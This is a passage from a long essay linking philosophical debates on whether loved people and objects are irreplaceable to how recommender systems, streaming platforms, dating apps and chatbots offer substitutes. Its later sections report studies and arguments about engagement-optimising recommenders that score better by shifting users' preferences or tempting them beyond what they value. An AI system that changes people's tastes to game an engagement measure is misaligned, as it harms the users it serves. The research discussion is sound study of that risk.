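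It isn't obvious, though, why an exact duplicate of Ada couldn't take part in the same conversation. Kreft has to rely on Velleman's claim that persons can't replace one another. Her theory uses desire to explain why the loss hurts, but not why the person is irreplaceable.

Velleman's and Kreft's explanations also apply only to persons, or at most to persons and some animals. A guitar, for example, has no beliefs to discuss. But people can share a history with a house or a song and commit themselves to it. If people do want objects as irreplaceable, history and commitment are the more promising explanations.

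### Trading up

Some philosophers still think that qualities are what justify love. Their position is known as the Qualities View, and the usual argument against it is the trading-up objection. Lewis, in *The aesthetics of coming to know someone*, sets the objection out in detail. With an invented couple, it goes like this:

1. According to the Qualities View, a woman's love for her partner is justified because she knows that he is witty, kind and clever.
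2. She can also know that a certain stranger is wittier, kinder and cleverer.
3. If these qualities justify love, then more of them justify it more.
4. She would therefore be more justified in loving the stranger than in loving her partner.

Critics reject the Qualities View because they consider this conclusion absurd. Some add that the view implies the woman would have a reason to leave her partner. Lewis denies that this follows, because a defender of the view can say that love, once it exists, calls for commitment.

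Lewis disputes the second premise. Words such as "witty" name coarse-grained qualities, which anyone can recognise in a stranger. Lewis thinks that only fine-grained qualities justify love, and that people have to know someone well to discover them. In his example, a funny person turns out, on closer acquaintance, to have a dry, deadpan humour that depends on an eye for pomposity and hypocrisy. The person jokes about the powerful but not the weak, is funniest when things are going badly, and knows when to be serious. If the jokes were cruel, being funny might be no reason to like the person at all.

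Could the woman in the example know such things about the stranger? Lewis considers three ways:

- She might meet him briefly, but a brief meeting is unlikely to reveal that much.
- A friend who knows both men might assure her that the stranger is the better one. Lewis answers that people can't hand over to somebody else the decision about whom to love, because making such judgements is part of becoming who they are.
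- She might study the stranger's letters until she knew his character in detail. But then he would hardly be a stranger, and it would no longer seem absurd to say that she could be justified in loving him.

The objection therefore applies to the Qualities View as Lewis understands it only if the objection is about fine-grained qualities, and in that case its conclusion is no longer absurd.

Lewis extends the argument to works of art. Suppose you love an album whose words you know by heart, and you love it for its vivacity, its soulfulness and the skill of the musicians. A reliable authority then tells you that another band's album has more of all three qualities. This gives you a reason to listen to the other album, but no reason to value your own any less, and you certainly shouldn't transfer your affection just because of what you were told. "Vivacity" is only a label for what you would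 find if you listened closely. It might be spontaneous playing and an unexpected rhythm, or forced cheerfulness copied from someone else.

Lewis's reply only partly supports irreplaceability. He says that even fine-grained qualities are generic, in the sense that any number of people could have them. He also allows that if the woman came to know the second man thoroughly and found him more worthy of love, she might be more justified in loving him. Grau's duplicate would have all of your friend's qualities, down to the timing of her jokes, and you would already know them. Lewis has shown why we shouldn't exchange someone we know for someone we have only heard about, but this gives us no reason to refuse a perfect copy.

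For albums this may be enough. Few listeners mind which disc or file they play, so long as it holds the right recording, but they would mind getting a different album that someone had also described as soulful. The particular thing a music lover wants is usually the recording, and each file is just a way to hear it. The equivalent of Grau's duplicate would be a different recording, by other musicians, that happened to sound exactly the same. Some listeners would accept it, but not those who care who made the music.

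### Dogs, erasers and the last umbrella

Grau opens his essay on irreplaceability with Missy, a dog whose owners funded a $2.3 million research project to clone her. They knew the clone would not be Missy, but they hoped to go on loving in the new dog what they had loved in her. Some critics called them too sentimental. Grau suspects they weren't sentimental enough, since a love that passes so easily to another dog with the same coat and temperament may never have been love for Missy. That seems a little harsh, because a new attachment can make a loss easier to live with without making up for it, as Kreft says of people who fall in love again after a bereavement.

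Objects can inspire the same kind of attachment. Grau says most people would refuse a perfect duplicate of the *Mona Lisa* because it would lack the original's connection with the artist. A parent may treasure a child's drawing that has little merit of its own. Matthes quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who kept one eraser for his whole academic career and would not have accepted another with the same rounded shape and dingy colour. "I want my eraser, with its history," Cohen wrote.

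But every object has its own history, even an umbrella, so if a distinct history were enough to make something irreplaceable, everything would be. Matthes proposes a stricter test, under which an object is "meaningfully irreplaceable" only if no plausible substitute would be valuable in the same way. Many treasured objects fail this test. If you value a brooch because it belonged to your great-grandmother, her other brooches may be valuable to you in the same way, and you could accept one in its place.

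Matthes goes further and argues that historical value and irreplaceability are different things. He imagines a world in which objects sometimes divide like cells. If your grandfather's ring divided, you would have two rings with the same past. Each could replace the other, but you would still value them for their history. Conversely, if only one umbrella remained in the world and nobody could make more, it would be irreplaceable, but people would still value it as a tool. Matthes thinks heirlooms matter because they connect us with a past we can't visit. Cohen may have had good reason to cherish his eraser even if a second one had been through the same years with him.

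Rarity is also easy to confuse with irreplaceability. Bradford, in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, argues that being one of a kind doesn't in itself make a thing more valuable. A toothbrush that leaves the factory twisted like a corkscrew is unique, but no more valuable for it. Bradford also rejects the reply that uniqueness adds value only to things that are already good. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive, and if uniqueness made a good violin more valuable, there would be some reason to destroy 649 of them to make the last one unique. Bradford thinks there is no such reason.

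Bradford proposes that a thing has irreplaceable value when the properties that make it good can't occur again. For example, nobody can now make another painting by Monet. Several objects may share such a property, so she disagrees with Matthes, who says that if two Warhol prints are valuable in the same way, neither is strictly irreplaceable. Bradford answers that a collector could replace a burnt print with the other one, but the world would have lost something that no new work could restore.

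Bradford also thinks that irreplaceability comes in degrees, and that the reasons to protect such objects grow faster as fewer of them remain. She suggests a curve such as y = 100/x, where x is the number left and y is the strength of the reason to protect each one. With 650 violins y is about 0.15, with two it is 50, and with one it is 100. The numbers are only illustrative, but the curve shows how the last violin could deserve special care without giving anyone a reason to destroy the others.

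Bradford's theory concerns reasons that apply to everybody, so it is a poor guide to what any one person wants. Cohen's eraser mattered to hardly anyone else, and a museum visitor may walk past a Monet without caring whether it is real. Bradford also says that her theory doesn't fully explain why people are irreplaceable.

### Which wants are singular?

What people accept is also an unreliable guide to what they wanted. Matthes discusses Kraut's example of Linus, the boy in the *Peanuts* comic strip who carries a security blanket. When someone takes it away, he at first rejects every other blanket. After three days he begins to consider alternatives, and after four he is attached to a new one. This doesn't show that any blanket would have done all along, because he may have got over a loss, as widowed people do when they remarry. Matthes also distinguishes what someone will accept from what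 they have reason to accept.

We learn more by asking what would satisfy someone before they have had to adjust. Someone who wants a litre of milk will take any carton of the same sort, and someone who wants background noise while cooking will take almost any radio station. Neither wants a singular object. Someone who has lost a paperback is in between, because another copy will usually make up for the loss completely but another novel won't. Kreft points out that if the owner had written notes in the margins, a new copy would make up for only part of the loss.

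The clearest singular wants are for particular people, but wants for a longtime pet, a childhood home or a late father's ring are plausibly singular too. A want for a song may or may not be singular. One couple may want to hear the recording from their wedding, while the people at the next table would be equally happy with any other slow song. Wants can also become singular over time. A family choosing a puppy might take any of the six in a litter, but a year later refuse to exchange theirs for one of its littermates.

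## Do platforms offer substitutes for the particular thing someone wanted?

A family can refuse to swap their puppy for another because they have lived with it for a year. A recommender system works only from records, and its designers decide how much of a person's history with a song it uses.

### Songs as lists of numbers

Many recommenders describe each item and each user with a list of numbers, called a vector. In a simple version with two numbers, a song's numbers might measure how gentle and how electronic it is, and a listener's would measure how much she likes each quality. The program scores a match by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

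Suppose a listener's vector is (0.9, 0.2). A song she has loved for ten years is (0.8, 0.3), and a song she has never heard is (0.85, 0.3).

Loved song: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

Unknown song: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.825

The unknown song ranks first because it is slightly gentler. Neither sum includes the fact that she danced to the other song at her sister's wedding, or even that she has heard it before. The program picks the song with the better qualities over the one she knows, as critics of the Qualities View say a lover would do with people if that view were true.

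In practice, nobody has to label songs as gentle. The program adjusts the numbers until the items people chose get high scores, and the positions in the list may not match any named quality. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this kind to the viewing of about two million American Netflix users, who had some 7,000 titles to choose from. Among the films they list for comparison, the closest to *Despicable Me 4* was *Sonic the Hedgehog 2*, with a similarity of 0.73 on a scale that ends at 1. *Minions*, which belongs to the same series as *Despicable Me 4*, scored 0.60.

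The toy version leaves out a lot that real systems use. Engineers could add 0.01 to a song's score for each time the listener has played it, and five plays would put the loved song back in front, at 0.83. The Netflix model uses history in a more elaborate way, combining the vectors of everything a viewer has watched, in order and with a weight for each, into a description of her current taste. Each title has its own vector, so the model doesn't treat all dating shows as the same. Outside the recommendations, Netflix's home page has a "continue watching" row that takes people back to the exact series they left unfinished.

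But people can play something repeatedly without being attached to it. Someone who falls asleep to the same recording of rain every night would give it an enormous bonus, even if any other recording of rain would do. Some recommendations also leave out favourites by design. When Zielnicki and colleagues simulate alternative algorithms, they exclude titles the user has already watched, to imitate a service meant for discovery. This is sensible, since few people need to be told about their favourite film, but the resulting list can contain only other films.

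Music listeners often have the opposite complaint, that platforms keep playing songs they already know. Morgan Sung, who presents a technology podcast for the broadcaster KQED, found that Spotify kept playing Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso" after music that sounded nothing like it, including the score of *Interstellar*. She suspected this was because she had played the song before. Another listener in the same episode complained that Spotify's song radio, which he used to find new music, mostly played songs he had already saved. A system that predicts which songs people won't skip may stick to familiar ones rather than replace them.

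### What people turn to instead

Economists can measure substitution with the diversion ratio. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines it as the fraction of consumers who switch to a particular second product, among those who leave the first when its price rises. Researchers can also calculate it when a product gets worse or disappears from sale, or by asking people for their second choice. *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis, 2022) gives the example "If you didn't buy a Camry what would you buy?" If Toyota stopped selling the Camry and 30 out of every 100 would-be buyers bought a Honda Accord, the diversion ratio from the Camry to the Accord would be 0.3. Some of the others might buy no car at all, which economists call choosing the outside option.

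Vector scores imply diversion ratios too. In the Netflix model, leaving aside a bonus for titles that the home page promotes, the chance that someone chooses item j is

Pr(j) = exp(score of j) / (1 + sum of exp(score) over all items)

where the 1 stands for choosing nothing. If our listener had only the two songs to choose from, the formula would give these results:

| | Both songs available | Loved song removed |
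|---|---|---|
| Loved song | 40% | – |
| Unknown song | 42% | 70% |
| Nothing | 18% | 30% |

Removing the loved song frees 40 percentage points, and 28 of them go to the unknown song, so the diversion ratio is 0.7. A listener devoted to the loved song might turn the music off instead, which would make the true ratio close to zero. The formula can't represent this for a single listener, because it always divides the freed percentage points among the remaining options in proportion to how likely each already was.

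Netflix measured diversion directly in a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, it gave one category, such as unscripted shows, more space in the recommendations and other titles less. The diversion ratio to a title was its gain in viewing divided by the total viewing lost by the titles made less prominent. The model's predictions matched these measurements well, with a correlation of 0.86.

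The experiment shows what viewers switch to, but it is a weak test of how attached they are to particular titles. The less prominent titles were still in the catalogue, so anyone who wanted a particular one could search for it, and those who switched were probably the people who cared least. Switching also doesn't show that they were equally happy with what they got. If platforms are making the things people want more interchangeable, diversion ratios should rise over the years, and a five-week experiment can't detect that.

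### Music made to fit a playlist

Platforms sometimes offer substitutes deliberately. In *The Ghosts in the Machine*, Liz Pelly (2025) draws on internal messages and interviews with former employees to describe a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content. Spotify presented it to its playlist editors in 2017, and internally described the material as "music commissioned to fit a certain playlist/mood with improved margins", meaning that Spotify paid less in royalties for it. Editors soon had a column on their dashboards showing how much of it each playlist contained. By 2023, according to Pelly, more than 150 playlists consisted almost entirely of this music, including "Deep Focus", "Cocktail Jazz" and "Bossa Nova Dinner".

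The music imitates playlists more than particular songs. A jazz musician told Pelly that a production company would send him links to the playlists it was targeting. He wrote tunes to match, and his group then recorded about fifteen of them in an hour or two, mostly in one take. The most common instruction was to play more simply. Another composer compared the work to advertising, where companies commission a cheaper version of a popular song.

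Spotify denies that it encouraged editors to add the music, and says that none of its licensing agreements promise a place on a playlist. The company says listening to these partners "has remained consistent, and low, over the past decade", in a statement printed in MIDiA Research's *Background music is a short-term win for DSPs*, but gives no figure. In *You choose the mood you seek* (2025), a former Spotify employee of ten years confirms that the company secretly favoured cheaper background music. The writer opposed the practice while working there, but doubted that it did enough damage for ending it to solve much. The writer also criticises Pelly for apparently interviewing only people who already agreed with her. It is therefore fairly well established that Spotify favoured this music, but still unclear how much.

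Many listeners probably didn't lose anything they particularly wanted. A source close to the company told Pelly that its own research had found many users were not looking for specific artists or albums and just wanted a soundtrack for studying or dinner. A competent stock recording can satisfy that want completely, because it was never for a particular piece of music. Streaming didn't create this kind of listening. Pelly says that the history of commercial radio is partly a history of it, and Brian Eno, who coined the term "ambient music" in the 1970s, wanted such music to be "as ignorable as it is interesting".

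In 2017 the music writer David Turner used streaming data to show that Spotify's "Ambient Chill" playlist had dropped most of its well-known artists, including Brian Eno, in favour of tracks from Epidemic Sound, a Swedish supplier of stock music. Eno's fans could still search for him by name, but someone who had never heard of him lost a chance to come across his music and perhaps grow attached to it.

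Pelly thinks this second loss is the serious one. On KQED's podcast she argued that listeners can't have a relationship with artists who don't exist. One track by "Ekfat" has had more than four million streams. Ekfat's invented biography describes a classically trained Icelandic producer who used to release music only on cassette. Listeners can still love the track, since real people made it and plenty of listeners love songs without knowing who wrote them. But a fan curious about Ekfat would find little else to love and no concerts to attend.

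False names are only part of the explanation. One musician had to release his Epidemic tracks under his real name, on his existing Spotify page. The page drew more plays when the tracks reached popular playlists, but he told Pelly that those listeners rarely explored the rest of his music.

### AI-generated tracks

Software can now produce this sort of music for even less. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all new music delivered to it. Yet these tracks make up only 1–3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning the plays were faked to collect royalties. If that rate still applied, genuine plays of AI music would be less than 0.5% of all streams. Many tracks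 have no listeners at all, and PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported that Deezer announced in July 2026 that it would delete AI tracks nobody had played for six months.

These figures may understate what happens elsewhere, because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and other services may do less to limit them. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other platforms in October 2026, and that nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two figures come from different groups, and one AI track in a library of hundreds replaces little, but together they suggest that many listeners have accepted AI music without realising it.

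Blind tests also suggest that listeners struggle to recognise it:

- In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed a test with two AI songs and one human one. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, guesswork alone would have let about one person in eight pass, so the songs may have been chosen in a way that misled people.
- *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) gave listeners one AI song and one by an independent artist and asked them to tell which was which. When the researchers paired the songs at random, listeners did no better than guessing.
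- *Melody or Machine* (2025) asked people to compare songs in pairs and ranked the sources with Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess. Songs from several AI models, including versions of Udio and Riffusion, came out as more realistic than the human-made ones.

None of these tests measured whether people would accept the substitute if they knew what it was. Listeners say they care about the difference. In the 2026 survey, 80% wanted labels on AI music, and 54% thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement. Far fewer objected to every use of AI, and 45% were happy for a favourite artist to use it to produce, mix or master tracks. Still, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity. Deezer, which commissioned the survey, sells a tool for detecting AI music, so it has an interest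 in the demand for labels.

Sienna Rose, a singer who is probably AI-generated, shows how disposable a performer can be to its creator. At least 45 songs appeared under that name between September and December 2025. Rose was first a white, red-haired singer-songwriter, then a brunette, and then a Black R&B singer. When the R&B songs became popular, the other two versions vanished from most streaming services. The creator evidently regarded the three as interchangeable, but fans of the surviving one may not have.

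### Partners with profiles

Dating apps raise a similar worry about people. A profile lists broad qualities, such as height and occupation, and users can quickly swipe to the next profile. *Online dating and love robots*, a philosophical essay on how technology may change romantic love, argues that this could make partners seem replaceable.

Dating apps ask people what they want before they have met anyone. A user might filter out everyone who is under six feet tall or earns less than £40,000 a year. The essay argues that this encourages the idea that a good partner arrives ready-made, like a pizza. But some of the best qualities in a partner take years to develop, such as knowing how to treat someone who is in a bad mood. Love also makes people value things they would never have put on a list, such as the way a partner snorts when laughing. Philosophers call this bestowal, as opposed to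 appraisal, which is a response to good qualities that were already there.

The essay then argues that if another partner is always easy to find, working through difficulties with the present one may begin to seem irrational. People would commit less readily, and everyone would lose some of the security that commitment provides. The essay admits that much of this is speculation.

The evidence is better on how people choose a partner than on what happens afterwards. Before a speed-dating event, the psychologists Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel asked people which qualities they wanted in a partner. The answers did not correlate with the qualities of the people they then wanted to date. Filters based on such answers may therefore be a poor way to find a partner. But the finding also weakens the worry that platforms make desires more alike, because it suggests that people forget their lists when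 they meet someone who interests them.

The essay also appeals to choice overload, the finding that people with many options can end up less satisfied with the one they pick. The sociologist Eva Illouz argues that people used to look for a relationship that was good enough, and now look for the best possible one. Even if this is right, regretting a choice among strangers is different from being willing to replace a partner of ten years. Robert Nozick, whom the essay also discusses, thought that a partner becomes the one person for someone only after the couple has formed a "we". On his view, an enormous supply of candidates wouldn't threaten an established couple, but it could do harm if it stopped people from staying together long enough to form a "we".

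We might therefore look at how long couples last. John Cacioppo and colleagues surveyed about 19,000 Americans who married between 2005 and 2012, and reported in 2013 that couples who met online were slightly less likely to have broken up than those who met offline. This counts against the simplest version of the worry. But the dating site eHarmony funded the research, nearly all of these couples married before Tinder existed, and a study of marriages leaves out anyone the apps discouraged from committing at all.

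### Attached to a chatbot

Some people have fallen in love with chatbots, even though the same software serves millions of users at once. If mass production made people treat things as replaceable, such software should be easy to give up. Kronika's *Love in the Age of Its Digital Reproducibility* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly one in five American adults said they had had romantic exchanges with a chatbot. It also discusses a retreat that the journalist Sam Apple organised for three people with AI partners. The three spent hours a day talking to their partners, edited them into their photographs, and seemed to love them as intensely as people love other human beings.

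Someone can love a chatbot intensely and still accept a substitute, so a better test is how people react when a company takes the chatbot away. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. The company presented the new model as a clear improvement, but many users demanded the old one back, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. These users had rejected a replacement that "scored" higher, as Nozick said a lover would.

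It is less clear that they wanted GPT-4o itself. Many complained that its successor was colder. They might have been content with a different model that was as warm as GPT-4o, in which case they wanted a combination of qualities rather than that particular model.

An earlier protest, by users of the companion app Replika, also suggests that people become attached to qualities. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, stopped the chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play, and many users said that their companion's personality had gone. Each companion still had the same name, appearance and history with its user. If that history were all that mattered, the change should have been easier to bear. The case resembles Pascal's, since the companions had lost their qualities without ceasing to exist. Still, few users seem to have thought that any other pleasant chatbot could replace their companion.

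The objection in Kronika's essay is that love must be directed at another person, and that someone in love with an AI "is really in a relationship with oneself". This may be a good reason not to call the attachment love, but it doesn't make the attachment any less specific to that AI. G. A. Cohen, for example, wouldn't have swapped his eraser for another, even though it had no feelings for him.

### Following an artist

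Music services hold records that could reveal attachment more directly than protests do. Someone who searches for a singer by name has asked for that singer. Following an artist is weaker evidence because it takes one tap and commits the listener to nothing. Repeat plays are ambiguous, as the recording of rain shows.

MIDiA Research's *The Music Industry’s Personalization Paradox* (2026) argues that personalised listening makes people more attached to the platform than to any artist. In its late-2025 survey, people aged 16 to 19 spent more hours a week streaming music than any other age group. But only about a third talked about music with friends or family at least once a month, a smaller share than in any other group except the over-65s. The article concludes that teenagers lack shared musical experiences because each hears a different stream of songs and often doesn't know what is playing.

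This is indirect evidence about attachment, because a teenager can be devoted to a singer and never mention her at dinner. The survey compares people of different ages at one moment, so it can't show whether today's teenagers talk about music less than teenagers did twenty years ago. The figures also don't separate the hours people spent on recommended songs from those spent on songs they had looked for.

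Even with that separation, a simple comparison would be misleading. People who search for a singer by name usually like her already, so they would probably play her songs more often than people who heard her on autoplay, whatever effect autoplay had. A fairer test would take people who don't know a singer and randomly assign them to discover her either through autoplay or through a page about her that they open themselves. A year later, researchers could count how many in each group had searched for her by name.

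## Why would optimising for engagement push people towards standard tastes?

A system tuned only to plays counts a play of a soundalike the same as a play of a beloved album. Critics make a stronger claim, that optimising for engagement pushes people towards standard tastes. They give three reasons: engagement is a poor guide to what people want, a program can score better by changing its users, and short tests weed out whatever takes time to like.

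### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it to control the economy. In its general form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. For example, misleading thumbnails spread on YouTube when the company ranked videos by clicks.

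A feed can promote videos that viewers don't value much, even if nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a video's watch time depends partly on how much viewers value it and partly on other things, such as a cliffhanger. Watch time may be a decent guide to value across all videos, but a ranking program picks the few with the longest watch times out of millions, and the other things will tend to be unusually strong in those few. The videos it picks will still be good if the other things never add more than a little watch time, but will mostly be cliffhangers if they occasionally add an enormous amount.

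Asking people what they want doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) simulates a user who is most satisfied by content close to a fixed personal preference. The user keeps telling the program whether to provide more or less of some quality, but past consumption biases these answers, which then affect what the program provides next. Over 100 rounds, the version of the program with the highest estimated satisfaction scored 61,099 on that estimate but only 986 on the user's true satisfaction. The paper presents this as a warning about feedback loops, not as evidence about real services.

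Whether optimising for a measure makes people's tastes more alike depends on what that measure gets wrong, and Goodhart's law doesn't predict the direction of the error.

### Misreading what people want

There is a reasonable case for relying on behavioural signals such as viewing time. They are plentiful and, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), they avoid the ambiguity of rating scales and record what people do rather than what they say. But engagement can have many causes, as Brown's example of the twelve-second pause showed. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) includes temptation among them, as when someone watches addictive videos.

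Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of temptation in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the user to a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In the model, two selves share each user. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay whenever the impulsive self loses interest. The outcome depends on four quantities:

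- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v̄ − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives:

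Expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected value of visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. Suppose each video is worth 3 on average, and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere:

| Feed | q | p | Videos per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
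| More moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

A company that sees visits grow from five videos to ten can't tell from their length whether it has doubled or halved their value to the user. If it keeps making the feed harder to stop watching, visits get longer until they are worth nothing to the user, who then abruptly quits. The company in this model is trying to please its users but misreads the evidence.

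More use doesn't always mean less value, though. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is not the most valuable one, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos when one short video could have answered the question. If nothing in the catalogue is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best a company can do for its users. Engagement and value can also rise together, up to a point, when the more gripping videos are better. A company could survey people after each visit, and if satisfaction falls as visits get longer, temptation is a likely reason.

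The model describes one user at a time, so it doesn't predict that different users will become more alike. It would predict this only if people's temptations were more alike than their considered preferences. That is plausible for some temptations, since almost everyone slows down to look at a car crash. But Kleinberg and colleagues note that people also differ in what tempts them, as some guests can't stop eating nuts and others can. A personalised feed might tempt one user with celebrity gossip and another with chess puzzles, and leave the two as different as before.

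The model is more relevant to substitution. Someone who scrolls on impulse isn't looking for any particular video, so the next gripping one will do. But the model can't show that feeds teach people to accept substitutes, because its videos are random draws from one pool and so interchangeable from the start.

### Ranking by stated preference

Experiments confirm that people often engage with things they say they would rather not see. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one recommender on each set of answers and tested both on 6,488 new participants. The "ideal" recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the "actual" one was more likely to suggest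 a celebrity paternity scandal.

The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders picked different articles. Some 52% of those who received the "actual" recommendation chose to read it, compared with 40% of those who received the "ideal" one. Everyone then had to read the article they had received. Readers of the "ideal" articles felt more strongly that reading had left them better off (3.91 versus 3.20 on a seven-point scale) and that it was time well spent. They were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service.

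But people enjoyed the "actual" articles more (4.02 to 3.52). This complicates the two-selves model, in which the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who reads about a paternity scandal after work may be enjoying a rest rather than giving in to a weakness. The experiment also covered only one article per person, so the findings may not apply to months of use.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the top ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected for each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users rated the engagement ranking's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, although Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. They rated its political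 tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it selected were also angrier and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than the most recent ones.

The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform might do better. Still, giving people what they ask for could narrow the range of political views they read.

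Judging by these results, engagement ranking in politics seems more likely to drive opposing groups apart than to make everyone alike, though members of each group could still become more like one another. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio reach a similar conclusion in *Ranking for engagement*, using a mathematical model in which giving more weight to likes and reshares increases polarisation.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. When these participants designed a feed for an invented person, they made one they considered more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. The study excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so it doesn't show how common the mismatch is.

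Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension on 15 users of YouTube Shorts for ten days. The extension prompted people as they scrolled to say what they wanted to see more or less of, and adjusted their feeds to match. Videos that people wanted made up 49% of these feeds, compared with 20% for a group who had to start any adjustment themselves, yet the two groups' feeds were about equally varied. With so few users this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a feed can be a poor match for what someone wants without being any less varied.

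### Rewards for changing the user

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a program that maximises clicks will change what people like as well as look for items they already like, because it gains when their preferences become easier to predict. If it can predict what someone will click on, it can show them more of it. Russell thinks people with extreme political views are easier to predict, and blames such programs for part of the resurgence of fascism.

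The argument depends on how far ahead the program's reward extends. Suppose a service shows a user ten songs a day and she plays six. If it instead showed her only one unfamiliar genre, she would play four a day for the first ten days, then acquire a taste for the genre and play eight a day. Leaving her taste alone earns more plays over ten days (60 against 40), but changing it earns more over a hundred (760 against 600). The program doesn't need to understand people to do this, because training keeps whatever settings earn the most plays.

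Engineers call a program myopic if its training rewards only the immediate response. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a change in training could make a supposedly myopic recommender do better by changing its audience. They simulated a news site with several types of user. Seeing an article made a user more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. They compared ordinary training with a method that trained 20 recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate.

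The second method made the predictions more accurate, but the users' interests also changed faster and further. In a typical run, all but one type of user had left within a few hundred steps. The users of a real service could likewise look more alike simply because some of them had left. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the changes in interest into the simulation. They found that the choice of training method can amplify such changes.

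Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked directly at long-term rewards. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle. Users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected the feed to offer. Users whose tastes lay in some parts of the circle also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

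A recommender trained on long-term rewards drove users' tastes to one spot. A myopic recommender had the same effect, but it was much weaker. Tastes stayed fairly spread out when recommendations were random. The long-term recommender scored 7.49 on the tastes users had at each moment, against 5.71 for the myopic one, but only −0.08 against 1.99 on the tastes they had started with. A version trained with a penalty for moving tastes away from where they had started, or would have gone under random recommendations, scored 5.28 on current tastes and 6.21 on the original ones. It had lower engagement than the long-term recommender but served users' original tastes much better.

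This looks like the convergence that critics describe, but the simulation's design made it likely. All the users began with similar tastes, and the convenient parts of the circle were the same for everyone. If different people had different convenient tastes, the same recommender might have made their tastes less alike.

#### Evidence from real platforms

Russell wrote as if deployed systems already worked this way. The Effective Altruism Forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes the passage and asks for evidence. Its writer accepts the argument in principle, but doubts that today's programs could gain much by changing people, compared with showing them what they already like. The writer also notes that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel can make their clicks more predictable without changing their preferences. One reply mentioned that Facebook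 had experimented with using reinforcement learning, a method that can reward long-term results, to decide which notifications to send. This suggests that Facebook had a system with the relevant incentive, but not that the system changed anyone's tastes. Carroll and colleagues also write that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

There is better evidence that feeds can affect attitudes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes an experiment with 9,386 people during the 2024 American election. For six months, a browser extension either applied one of five alternative rankings to participants' feeds on three platforms or left the feeds unchanged. The alternative rankings reduced polarisation. But the researchers had designed them to do this, so the experiment doesn't show that a commercial system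 has learned to change people for profit. Engagement didn't fall along with polarisation, which is some evidence against the view that platforms profit by making people extreme.

Only a platform could test this directly. It could randomly assign some users to a recommender that maximises long-term rewards and others to one that maximises only immediate rewards, then give everyone the same random recommendations for a while. If Russell is right, the first group's choices during that period should be easier to predict than the second group's.

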